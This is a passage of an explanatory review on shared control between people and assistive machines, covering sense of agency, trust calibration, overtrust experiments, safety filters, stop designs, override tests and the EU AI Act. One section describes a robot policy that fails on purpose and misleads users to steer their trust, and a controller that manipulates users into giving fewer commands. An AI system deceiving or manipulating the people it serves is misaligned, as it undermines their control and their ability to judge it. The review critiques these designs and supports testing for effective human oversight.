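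Real assistance can raise the sense of agency too. In *The Role of Variability in Human–Machine Interaction Experience*, Kille, Hagemann and colleagues (2026) asked 41 people to steer a heavy simulated object between four points by moving the end of a robot arm. People never follow exactly the same path twice, and most of this variation is harmless if they still reach the target. In one condition, the robot's assistance suppressed the variation. In another, the robot helped less along the way and more near the target, which left people freer to choose their path.

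| | No help | Help that suppressed variation | Help that allowed variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sideways variance | 1.11 cm² | 0.33 cm² | 0.65 cm² |
| Error at the target | 2.35 cm | 0.69 cm | 0.60 cm |
| Sense of agency (1–7) | 4.82 | 5.35 | 5.46 |
| Usability (1–7) | 3.80 | 5.27 | 5.85 |

Participants felt more agency with either kind of help than without it. Agency did not differ measurably between the two kinds, although one allowed about twice as much variation as the other. The freer kind was more usable, mainly because participants found it easier to use. Kille and colleagues think that people judged their agency mostly by whether they reached the target. This fits the finding in *The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome* (David, Skoruppa and colleagues, 2016), where participants tapped a finger, saw a virtual hand tap and heard a sound. Interfering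 with the sound, the outcome of the tap, affected agency more than interfering with the virtual hand's movement.

In Kille and colleagues' task, the person and the robot always had the same target, so the robot never needed to yield. Participants' greater sense of agency was harmless, and perhaps even justified, since they got where they wanted to go. If the robot had been heading for the wrong point, an agency rating that mainly reflects success might have shown the experimenter the problem only after the movement had failed.

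A display can create the same impression without help from the motors. In *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements*, participants traced a path with one hand while a virtual ball appeared to mark its position. In some conditions, the ball was halfway between where the hand was and where it should have been. This is linear blending with an α of 0.5, applied to the display instead of the movement. On a remote robot, such a display would make the operator feel more skilful while hiding half of every error. If the gripper were 4 centimetres from the cup, it would seem to be 2 centimetres away, and the operator would stop too soon.

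### An extra thumb

In the experiments so far, people felt agency over movements that a machine had partly or wholly produced. Kieliba and colleagues (2021), in *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural body representation*, studied a device that the wearer controls completely, a robotic thumb worn on the little-finger side of the hand. The wearer moves it by pressing down with the big toes. Participants trained with it for five days, in the laboratory and in daily life, practising tasks that normally take two hands.

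By the end, participants could move the thumb more skilfully and coordinate it better with their fingers, even when they could not see it or had to think about something else. The thumb also felt more like part of their body. Brain scans showed that activity for the fingers of the hand that wore the thumb had become slightly less distinct, even when the thumb was off. This is a possible drawback of extending the body, but it is unclear whether it affects how people use the hand without the thumb.

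The feeling of embodiment grew along with real control because the thumb moved only when the wearer used their toes. Suppose its maker added software that closed the thumb whenever the wearer reached for a bottle. The thumb might still feel like the wearer's own, because they would expect it to close and would see it close, but their toes might gradually stop pressing. To find out whether the wearer or the software was moving the thumb, an experimenter could ask wearers to keep the thumb open while reaching for the bottle, or switch off the toe sensors without telling them. If they noticed no difference, the software would be controlling the thumb.

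### When the actuator acts on the brain

In deep brain stimulation, the actuator is a set of electrodes inside the brain. For people with Parkinson's disease, stimulation can reduce tremor and stiffness so that they can move fluently again. But Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, quotes patients who said "I feel like a robot" or "I feel like an electric doll". This may be the reverse of what happened with the random cursor, since the stimulation can give people more control over their limbs while making them feel less like the source of their actions. Reactions vary, though, and other users of neural devices describe themselves as active operators.

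These patients had conventional stimulators, which run on settings chosen by a doctor. An adaptive stimulator records brain activity and adjusts itself, so it also controls when stimulation occurs. Richter discusses the fictional case of Cora, whose stimulator detects and treats her depression automatically. At a funeral, she would have good reason to be sad, but the device may register only a pattern to correct. Afterwards, she may not be able to tell whether her calm came from her or the device.

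If Cora's stimulator lifts her mood, it may also remove her wish to grieve, and with it her reason to switch the device off. A robotic arm does not create this problem, because if it goes to the coffee, the woman still wants water and can object. An experimenter could not test for a conflict by asking only what Cora wants at that moment, because the stimulator may have influenced her answer. Doctors have a similar difficulty with consent, because it is unclear whether to ask for it with the stimulation on or off. A better test would be to record in advance when she wants to be left alone, ask her again with the stimulator on and off, and look for disagreements. Even then, someone would have to decide which answer counts, and her answer with the stimulator off may reflect the depression.

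Richter argues that patients can let a device make such decisions as long as they can understand, challenge and interrupt them. Asking Cora before every stimulation would protect her choice, but it would be impractical if the device has to act several times a day, and someone who is severely depressed may not have the will to agree. For epilepsy, a device could warn of a seizure and leave the patient to take medicine or stop what they are doing. The patient then keeps the decision but must make it in time, as the driver must in a takeover.

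### Could overriding become unthinkable?

Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, takes the worry about integration furthest. He imagines fighter pilots who supervise armed drones through a brain-computer interface that also sends the drones' data directly into the pilot's brain. With no screen between them, a pilot might feel so at one with the AI that the idea of overriding it would "cease to make any sense", even with a working stop command.

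The scenario is speculative, and Enemark cites analysts who draw the opposite conclusion. They expect machines to become so fast that a brain interface may be the only way for people to stay involved in decisions. Enemark accepts that the interface could help a pilot intervene sooner.

His argument depends on two claims. The first is that close integration removes the signs by which people distinguish the machine's output from their own actions. Evans and colleagues' results support this, since participants often felt in control of a cursor that did not respond to them. The second is that people who miss these signs will also fail to object when the machine is wrong. The evidence suggests otherwise. The same participants mostly denied control when the cursor moved against the arrow, and the man with the implant disowned his hand when it did the opposite of what he had attempted.

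They could recognise the error because they had their own goal and could see or feel the result. Enemark's pilot may have neither advantage. If the AI both selects the target and supplies the picture of it, the pilot can only check the machine's choice against the machine's own information. Douer and Meyer's operators are in the same position, since they cannot evaluate the information the machine gives them. This can happen just as easily with an ordinary screen, so the lack of independent information is probably the more immediate danger.

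Integration might still add to it if pilots could not tell which impressions came from the drone. Researchers could test this by sending people the same false targets through a screen and through a brain interface, with the same independent evidence in both cases, and counting how often they cancel the attack. If they cancelled less often with the brain interface, Enemark would be right about integration itself.

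Integration can also be a mark of skill. A carpenter hits the nail better without having to think about the hammer, and can still stop mid-swing. Richter calls a tool "ready-to-hand" when it no longer appears to the user as an object. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, plays chess on a computer by imagining movements of the cursor. Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, quotes him as saying that this "just became intuitive". On this view, a user who doesn't have to think about the device can focus more on the result and notice sooner when it is wrong.

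A hammer, however, responds the same way every time. A robotic arm with an adaptive assistance policy may respond differently after an update, or when its confidence in a goal rises, so a skilled user's expectations can become outdated. A patient also cannot remove an implant as easily as a carpenter can put down a hammer.

Which view is right probably depends on what the user has stopped thinking about. The woman loses little if the grip of her robotic fingers feels like her own, because she never wanted to decide how hard each finger presses. If she decides on water before the arm moves, she will notice when it brings coffee. But if she also stops thinking about which drink she wants, she has no decision to compare the result with.

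The woman is most likely to lose control of the device while she is still making up her mind. Mehta describes ordinary action as an intention leading directly to a movement. With many brain interfaces, the user first has to imagine the movement, and the decoder acts on what they imagine. While the woman is choosing, she may picture herself reaching for the coffee and then for the water, and the decoder may act on the first picture. Mehta calls such a movement voluntary but unintentional, since she imagined it on purpose but had not decided to do it. His argument is philosophical, and he does not measure how often this happens.

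The comparator account suggests why she might let the mistake pass. The arm does what she has just pictured, so the movement may well feel like her own, and she may conclude that she must have wanted coffee. Requiring a separate signal to confirm the choice, such as clenching her jaw, would prevent this. But it would also make the arm feel less like part of her body, because people don't have to confirm a movement of their own hand before it starts.

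## When does an operator trust the machine too much or too little?

A confirming signal such as a jaw clench protects the woman only if she thinks before she gives it. If the robotic arm has proposed the right drink every day for months, she may clench out of habit, even though her override works, and get coffee when she wanted water. If the arm scalded her last week, she may keep overriding it to steer it herself, although it spills less than she does.

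### Trust, reliance and reliability

Reliability is how often the machine does the right thing in a given situation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, such as letting a robotic arm finish a movement or looking away while it works.

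Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. The woman may trust the drinking routine but steer by hand because the routine takes too long to start, or distrust it but use it because no carer is in the house. If the arm feels like part of her body, she may not think of it as something to trust. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In one experiment that Lee and See review, participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system, even though its performance came from their own behaviour and was exactly as good.

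Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust can lead an operator to rely on a machine too much, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call misuse. Distrust can lead to disuse, where the operator neglects a machine that would help. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system failed. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. They also describe disuse in some paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit of using them.

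An operator's trust can match a machine's average reliability and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose the arm picks up the cup correctly 99% of the time in daylight but only 80% of the time after dark, when its camera works poorly. If a fifth of the woman's drinks come after dark, the average is about 95%. If she always expects 95%, she trusts the arm slightly too little by day and far too much after dark. Lee and See therefore also ask whether trust differs between levels of capability (resolution) and whether it applies to a particular function or moment (specificity).

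### Why most interventions are unnecessary

If a machine rarely fails, even an alert operator will usually be wrong to intervene. Suppose a robot arm fails once in 1,000 actions, and the operator detects 90% of its failures but also mistakes 5% of its correct actions for failures. In 100,000 actions, the arm fails 100 times, and she stops 90 of those failures. She also stops 4,995 of the 99,900 correct actions. Only 90 of her 5,085 interventions, or 1.8%, are warranted.

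At 50 actions a day, she will notice that the arm fails about once in 20 days and that in the same period she interrupts it about 50 times when nothing is wrong. A sensible person would start to wait for stronger evidence before stepping in. Under the standard model of signal detection, in which the evidence varies along a bell curve, she detects only 43% of the failures if she becomes strict enough to cut her false alarms from 5% to 0.1%.

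| In 100,000 actions | Steps in readily | Waits for stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failures stopped | 90 | 43 |
| Failures missed | 10 | 57 |
| Needless interventions | 4,995 | 100 |
| Warranted share of interventions | 1.8% | 30% |

Intervening more readily stops 47 more failures but causes 4,895 more needless interruptions, so it is better only if a missed failure is more than about 100 times as bad as a needless interruption. That is probably true of boiling water near her face but not of the wrong drink. A policy that misses most failures can therefore be reasonable for minor errors, but she risks carrying the habit over to serious ones.

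Users learn little about rare failures from experience. If the arm fails on average once in 1,000 actions, about 37% of users will see no failure in their first 1,000. If it fails once in 10,000, about 90% will see none. A user who has seen no failures by then cannot tell which arm she has, although one fails ten times as often.

Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms commonly lead people to stop using automation, and that these alarms often occur because designers set the threshold without considering how rare the dangerous event is. Uber's engineers had delayed emergency braking in the Tempe car because of false alarms.

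In experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed many. Repeating the test with experienced pilots and with rarer faults gave the same result. In another experiment, operators who had taken over the monitoring by hand for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting failures afterwards. Asking people how trusting they are seems a poor way to predict who will miss a failure. In one study, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected more failures than the others did (53.4% compared with 18.7%).

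### How trust rises, falls and recovers

Trust is part of a closed loop of its own. The person watches the machine, trusts it more or less as a result, and then decides whether to keep using it, which determines what they see next. A simple version of this loop is

T_new = T + k × (outcome − T)

where T is trust between 0 and 1, the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and k sets how far one event moves trust. Suppose k is 0.05 after a success and 0.4 after a failure. If the woman's trust is 0.9 when the arm spills her drink, it falls to 0.54, and she needs 30 successes in a row to get back to 0.9.

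She may never see them. If she uses the assistance only while her trust is at least 0.55, she now steers by hand and cannot watch the software succeed, so her trust stays at 0.54. If another user's trust started at 0.95, it would fall to 0.57, and she would keep the assistance on and regain trust. Lee and See describe the same divergence in real operators, where a small difference in initial trust can lead one person to rely on the automation and another to give it up. They suggest that the divergence is worst for machines that carry out actions, because an operator can check a machine's advice without following it.

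Process-control experiments support a model of this general form. Trust changed most just after a fault and then more slowly, and such models accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. If trust lags far behind the machine's real performance, the lag acts like a delay in any other control loop, and the operator switches the machine off after it has recovered and back on as it starts to fail.

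Operators tend to trust a machine more when it works well. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues of 142 studies with 7,458 participants. Trust correlated with the robot's performance at 0.60, compared with 0.27 for the operator's ability and 0.22 for personal characteristics such as a general tendency to trust. Failures also reduced trust more than comparable successes increased it. However, a correlation of 0.60 leaves about 64% of the variation in trust unexplained. People can also respond only to performance they see, so the correlation is of little use in predicting trust in a machine that fails once in 1,000 actions.

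Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tracked how trust rose and fell within single drives. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving travelled the same 33 kilometres of motorway three times in a simulator. The car drove itself, and they could watch YouTube videos on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. In the first drive, it was sunny and the car drove well. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and participants believed that half their pay depended on how well the drive went.

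| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

The participants' reliance changed along with their trust, as a designer would hope. But the slight swerves also made the car look less competent, so the experiment cannot separate the participants' response to risk from their response to the car's performance.

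In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by an average of 31% when this happened early in the drive and 35% when it happened late, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who saw the failures early, trust was rising again ten seconds after the second one and recovered fully before the drive ended. They also went back to watching videos as quickly as they had looked up.

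Ebinger and colleagues want to help drivers regain trust sooner, because a driver who has lost trust in the automation also loses its benefits. The regained trust would be calibrated if someone had repaired the fault, but otherwise it would be overtrust. These drivers knew only that the car had left its lane twice and then driven well for about ten minutes, which is weak evidence that it would not leave its lane again.

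### Following a faulty robot

In an emergency, people may follow a machine even just after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead volunteers to a meeting room and then staged a fire. According to Georgia Tech's own account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher. It led some volunteers into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the meeting room. Once the volunteers were inside with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit they had come in through.

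All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it guide badly. Further experiments with other kinds of failure brought the total to 42 people. According to Robinette, quoted in R&D World, 37 of them followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions, and only three left by the marked exit. The five who did not follow it must all have been in the later experiments. In some of those, an experimenter had told the volunteers that the robot was broken, or the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. People questioned the robot only when it made mistakes during the emergency itself, and some followed it even then.

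Only about 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot guide badly. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, about one in 18 groups of that size would contain no refusals. The researchers also measured reliance, which can have reasons other than trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that they considered whether the volunteers felt no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the study. Most of the volunteers were students, who may trust technology more than other people do.

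The pressure of the emergency may also have affected the result. By contrast, Georgia Tech reports that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Wagner argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that people in an emergency tend to be tense and pliable, and react to a robot without considering its performance. Results from calm laboratory studies therefore may not apply to real emergencies. The evacuation study has a similar limitation because its smoke was artificial.

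Lee and See offer another explanation. They distinguish trust based on a machine's performance from trust based on its purpose, and report that a written description of the purpose can give operators high trust before they have seen the machine work. The words on the robot's side were such a description, so volunteers may have concluded that the robot was bad at finding meeting rooms but had been built for fires.

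Almost none of the volunteers took the other way out they knew, though by the four tests they were in full control of where they went. The robot never moved anyone, and they could have turned round at any moment.

### A robot that acts on its estimate of trust

A machine could try to correct an operator who trusts it too much or too little. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a controller that estimates how much a person trusts a robot arm and plans the arm's actions accordingly. The robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The robot cannot observe trust directly, so it assigns a probability to each trust level from 1 to 7 and updates the probabilities after every action. If the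 person stops it from taking a bottle, where little is at stake, their trust is probably low.

The controller needs to know how trust changes and how it affects interventions. The team learned both from 222 people who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to intervene and rated their trust. In the resulting model, the probability that a person lets the robot continue is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), with v = b × r_success + (1 − b) × r_failure

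where b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, which rises with trust, and each r is the score for that outcome. For the wine glass, success scores 3 and failure −9. Someone who gives the robot a 75% chance of success lets it continue half the time. If that belief rises to 90%, they do so 86% of the time. Dropping a sealed bottle costs nothing, so people let the robot try even when they trust it little.

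The controller therefore started with the bottles and left the glass until last. A comparison robot that ignored trust went for the glass first because it had the highest score. The rate of interventions on the glass was 31% lower with the trust-aware robot among 201 people online, and 71% lower among 20 people who worked with a real arm.

The robot never dropped anything in these experiments, so every intervention was needless. Nobody tested whether the same people would have stopped the robot if it had been about to break the glass. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, so part of the benefit may come from handling the risky object last, which an engineer could program without estimating anyone's trust.

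Chen and colleagues then calculated what the robot should do if it dropped the glass 90% of the time and could fail on purpose. Under the resulting policy, the robot first reaches for the can to see whether the person intervenes. If they do not, it infers that they trust it too much and deliberately fails to pick up the bottles, so that the person will step in when it reaches for the glass. In 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for one designed to maximise trust. The team has not reported testing the policy on people.

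Both scores are worse than the zero the pair would get if the person cleared the whole table. In the model, the robot has to reach for every object in turn and cannot speak, so it cannot leave the glass to the person without deceiving them. A light on the arm that means "please take this one" would make the deception unnecessary.

Deliberate failure also makes it harder for users to calibrate their trust, because once they learn that some failures are staged, they can no longer judge the robot's ability from what it drops. The same tactic could extend to advice. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes two models of how people respond to a robot they distrust, one in which they ignore its advice and one in which they do the opposite. A controller that assumed the second model could steer a distrustful user toward an action by recommending the opposite.

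The deeper risk is in the score, because Chen and colleagues assume that a success by the robot is always better than an intervention, since it saves the person effort. For someone who wants to pour her own wine, the robot's success is the worse outcome. A controller with that score would treat her wish to take part as low trust and try to raise her trust. It could shape her experience so that she gave fewer commands, without blocking any of them, much as the machine in the cursor game steered people to its own optimum.

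### Explanations and confidence displays

A display can inform the operator, but it can also raise the operator's trust without making that trust more accurate. Lee and See review many features that increase trust but have no link to a machine's ability, such as a formal photograph of the author beside an article. People relied more on a system that pointed out targets when the images were more realistic, and pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

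Other displays improved reliance because they showed when the machine was likely to be right. When a display made reliable sources brighter than unreliable ones, people gave the reliable sources more weight. Pilots divided their attention better between a tool's predictions of aircraft positions and the raw data when they knew the tool was sometimes wrong. Training air traffic controllers on when a decision aid is reliable also made their trust in it more appropriate.

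An experimenter can tell the two effects apart by counting correct and wrong proposals separately. Suppose, for illustration, that the arm proposes a drink 100 times and is right 90 times.

| | Correct proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 72 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 78 |
| Persuasive explanation | 86 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 95 |
| Informative confidence display | 86 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 89 |

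In a study that measured only trust or acceptance, the persuasive explanation would score higher than the confidence display, even though the woman gets the wrong drink three times as often with it. *Trust in automation* therefore advises designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

The evidence on explanations by current AI systems is harder to interpret. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that people frequently follow AI advice even when it contradicts other information or their own judgement. It adds that measuring calibration requires independent evidence of the system's performance. The study had no such evidence, so users were asked whether they thought their trust matched the system's performance, and a user misled by a fluent explanation would probably say yes.

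An explanation also takes time to read. Before the arm moves, the woman could read a sentence about why it has proposed coffee, but she could not read one while the cup is slipping. A single confidence figure is quicker to read, but it helps only if proposals marked 90% are right about nine times in ten.

The arm's confidence may fail this test when she most needs it. Under the distance rule described earlier, it rises as the hand approaches any cup, whether or not she wants that one. If she had learned to trust high figures, the display would lead her to stop resisting just before the fingers closed on the coffee.

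## Which designs and tests keep the person in effective control?

The arm's confidence may be highest just as its fingers close on the wrong cup, so the woman needs safeguards that work even when the software detects no error. Engineers have several, each of which prevents a particular kind of failure and has its own drawback.

### A cap on the machine's force

A cap on the machine's force lets the person overpower it when the two conflict. For cars, UN Regulation No 79 on steering equipment requires that a driver be able to override automatic steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram bag.

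A cap on the machine's commands has to cover their total effect as well as the size of each command. MCAS, the software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, overrode the pilots by repeating a command of limited size. Boeing's revised version acts only once each time the aircraft climbs too steeply, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column.

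Force can also build up in an exoskeleton. Some position controllers use integral action, so the motor pushes harder the longer a joint stays away from its target. If the wearer resists, the push grows until the wearer gives in or the motor reaches its limit. Costanzi and colleagues recommend compliant control for devices that assist movement, but they accept stiff position control for patients who cannot move the limb themselves. Compliant control lets the wearer push the device off its path against a resistance that the engineer has chosen, though the device follows the path less exactly.

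When a woman steers with brain signals, the cap limits the machine's share of the blended command. If her strongest command is 80% of the machine's in the morning and 40% when she is tired, the largest machine share she can reverse falls from 0.44 to 0.29. A fixed cap has to be low enough for when she is most tired, so on a good morning she gets less help with a noisy signal than she could safely use. A buyer may also find the cap hard to check, because studies of muscle-controlled arm exoskeletons rarely report how much the device assists, as Costanzi and colleagues found.

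### Filters that act only near a limit

A cap also holds the machine back when it is right, for example when the woman is about to swing hot coffee into her face. A safety filter leaves her commands alone until the arm gets close to a limit. Engineers describe the distance from the limit with a number h, which is positive where the arm is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows a command only if

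dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is how fast h would change under that command, and γ sets how early the filter starts to act. If a command breaks this condition, the filter replaces it with the closest one that meets it.

If h is the distance in centimetres between the cup and a limit at her mouth, and γ is 2 per second, the cup may approach at up to 40 centimetres per second when it is 20 centimetres from the limit, but at only 2 centimetres per second when it is 1 centimetre away. If the arm's top speed is 20 centimetres per second, the filter has no effect until the cup is within 10 centimetres of the limit.

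If the limit were exactly at her lips, the cup would keep slowing down and never reach them. The engineer can place the limit 1 centimetre behind her lips, so that the cup touches them at no more than 2 centimetres per second. The cup then takes about 1.2 seconds instead of 0.5 to cover the last 9 centimetres before contact. However, the filter depends on accurate sensors. If the camera places her mouth 3 centimetres too far away, the cup may touch her lips at 8 centimetres per second.

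The filter does not select a target, so the woman still chooses the cup. But whoever sets the limits can take that choice away. A rule that keeps the hand 20 centimetres from anything fragile would stop her from reaching a glass of water. The engineer should therefore record how often and where the filter changes her commands.

### Why a stop can be dangerous

A stop protects the user when the main software has crashed or keeps misreading commands, so it needs its own sensor and circuit. It also has to leave the machine in a safe state. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop: the first cuts the power at once, the second brings the machine to rest and then cuts the power, and the third brings it to rest and keeps the power on. If a robotic arm is holding hot coffee, the first kind could let the cup drop unless brakes lock the joints, while the third can hold the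 cup level.

Someone in a walking exoskeleton may have no safe position to stop in. If the joints freeze in mid-step, the wearer tips over. With the body's weight 0.9 metres above the ground, the distance it has tipped beyond the toes grows roughly tenfold in 0.9 seconds, for example from 3 centimetres to 30, and faster if the wearer was already moving forward. Cutting the power also lets the wearer fall if their legs cannot hold them. The exoskeleton has to finish the step and bring both feet to the ground before it stops.

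Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rule on driver assistance, a car should warn a driver who stops paying attention and come to a complete stop if the driver does not respond. From 130 kilometres per hour, braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 18 seconds and 326 metres, with nobody supervising the car. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 7 seconds and 130 metres, but gives the driver behind much less time to react.

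A controlled stop, such as an exoskeleton finishing a step or a car steering to the hard shoulder, requires working sensors and software, but an independent stop should not rely on them. Using both in sequence can reduce this conflict. In an exoskeleton, the user's signal first triggers a controlled stop through the main software. If the exoskeleton is not standing still within, say, a second, a separate circuit makes the joints give way slowly, so that the wearer sinks instead of falling. The separate circuit adds parts that can fail and causes some unnecessary stops.

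### Slower learning

Caps and filters may not help if the machine learns to change what the person wants to do. In the policy-learning experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, an algorithm led people to the algorithm's optimum without blocking any commands. Designers can make this less likely by pausing all learning during a movement, limiting how much the software may change in a week, and letting the user go back to an earlier version. However, these restrictions leave the decoder increasingly out of date as the user's signals change.

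A designer can avoid part of this drawback by keeping the assistance policy fixed while the decoder learns. The device then adapts to the woman's signals without changing how strongly it helps. Costanzi and colleagues recommend building the two as separate modules and tuning the policy last, so that an engineer can trace a change in comfort or effort to the policy. In many newer systems, a single model learns both decoding and assistance, which makes it hard to freeze one while the other keeps learning.

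Limiting how fast the machine learns can also hide the change. If the machine's share of the command rises from 0.30 by 0.02 a week, nobody is likely to notice the weekly change. But by the eighth week, a woman whose strongest command is 80% as strong as the machine's could no longer reverse the arm. The designer therefore has to limit the total change as well.

### Confirmation that depends on the stakes

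Asking the woman to confirm every movement would tire her and teach her to agree without thinking. A designer can reserve the question for cases where it is worth the time, which means that

p × c × H > T

where p is the chance that the arm is about to do the wrong thing, c is the chance that she catches the mistake when asked, H is the harm, and T is the cost of asking. Say that a confirmation takes 2 seconds, a wrong drink costs her a minute, and she catches 90% of mistakes. The arm should then ask if it is more than about 4% likely to be wrong. If she counts a scald as equal to an hour lost, the arm should ask at 0.06%. And if too many questions make her confirm out of habit, so that she catches only 30% of mistakes, asking about an ordinary drink is not worth it until the chance of a mistake exceeds 11%.

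Nagarajan proposes a more general rule of this kind, the Slow-Fast gate. It is a layer of software that chooses one of three modes of assistance at each moment:

m = π(E, U, S, F, G)

Here m is the mode and π is the rule that selects it. E is the evidence from the decoder, U the uncertainty, S the stakes, F the user's state (such as fatigue), and G the goals that the user or a clinician has set. In fast mode, the device helps without asking, for example by smoothing a movement. In guarded mode, it might display its confidence, offer ranked alternatives or restrict what the arm can do. In slow mode, it asks for explicit confirmation, does nothing, consults a clinician or returns control to the user. The arm might carry water to the table in fast mode and switch to slow mode before tilting a cup of hot coffee at her lips.

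Nagarajan describes the gate as a framework for others to test and reports no trial of it. The designer still has to do the hardest part, which is estimating each input and setting the thresholds for each device. The formula also has no separate term for the time left to act. When a full cup slips, the stakes are high and the software's estimate of what the woman wants may be uncertain. Both conditions point to slow mode, but there is no time to ask her. A designer would have to exempt fast reflexes from the gate or add time as a sixth input.

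Nagarajan lists fatigue among the signs that should make the device more cautious, so a tired woman may have to answer more questions just when she has the least energy for them. The device would also have to detect that she is tired. Liu and colleagues suggest that brain signals of attention or mental load could regulate how much authority a robot has, but they consider the instability of these signals a major challenge.

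### A test protocol for the arm

An engineer can test whether these safeguards work by having the user operate the arm. Four cups stand on the table, filled with cold water for safety. Before each trial, a card tells the woman which cup to fetch. The software never receives that information, and each cup comes up equally often, so the arm can't succeed by learning her favourite.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Sign of effective control | Warning sign |
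|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-only runs | Replaces her live signals with a recording | The right cup arrives about one time in four, as by luck | The right cup arrives nearly as often as when she steers |
| Conflicting goals | Secretly gives the software a different cup as its target | She still gets her cup | The software's cup arrives |
| Added delay | Delays her commands by 0.1 to 0.4 seconds | The hand slows a little but does not swing | The hand starts to swing at the shortest delay |
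| Override time | Signals her to stop at an unpredictable moment | The arm is in a safe state before harm could occur | The slowest stops come too late |
| Withdrawal of assistance | Turns the help off for some trials, over several months | She overrides the arm as well as before | She overrides it less often or more slowly |

In 40 machine-only runs, the arm would bring the right cup by chance about ten times and rarely more than 16. The recordings have to come from trials with randomly chosen cups, because otherwise they might indicate the right cup. If the arm succeeds 36 times out of 40 when she steers and 11 times with a recording, her commands determine which cup arrives. But 30 successes with a recording would mean that the software is receiving information about the right cup from another source, which the experimenter has to find.

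Conflict trials should begin at different distances from the wrong cup, since a user may always be able to redirect the hand early in its movement but never late. The experimenter can then find the point beyond which the user cannot turn the hand around. The experimenter must also mix these trials with ordinary ones, so that the user does not know when to expect a conflict. Showing that failures are rare takes many conflict trials: after 30 without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, and it takes about 300 without a failure to lower that limit to 1%.

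If adding 0.1 seconds in the delay test makes the hand start to swing, the loop has almost no delay to spare, and a slower decoder could make the arm unusable. If adding 0.4 seconds makes no difference, the loop may have plenty to spare, or the machine may be doing most of the steering. The machine-only runs help show which is true.

Slow overrides matter more than the average override time. Suppose a user usually stops an AI-driven arm in 0.8 seconds, but takes 1.5 seconds or more in one trial out of twenty. If a mistake becomes visible when the hand is 15 centimetres from doing harm, the designer should limit the hand's speed there to 10 centimetres per second, which gives the user 1.5 seconds to stop it. People react faster when they expect a test, so the experimenter should also run some tests without warning, but with the user's consent, after the arm has worked well for weeks.

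When the assistance is off, the experimenter should record both how well she fetches a cup and how strong a command she can give. She may fetch cups less well but still win every conflict once the assistance is back on. In that case she has lost some skill but not control, which would be a failure in assist-as-needed training but not necessarily for her. If she also starts losing conflicts, the assistance has weakened her ability to override it.

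Nagarajan recommends recording how often users override a device, how quickly they correct it and how often it asks for confirmation. These figures are easy to collect at home, but a low override rate may only mean that the user has given up correcting the device. Conflict trials, in which the experimenter knows that the device is wrong, can reveal this. Nagarajan also wants researchers to report when a device acts by itself, asks the user, does nothing or hands back control. Otherwise, readers might credit the decoder with an improvement that came from the device's assistance.

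### What the rules demand

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to demanding effective control by name. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must allow the people assigned to oversee it to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article sets no time limit for an override to take effect and prescribes no test of override times, though a manufacturer could use measured times to show that oversight is effective.

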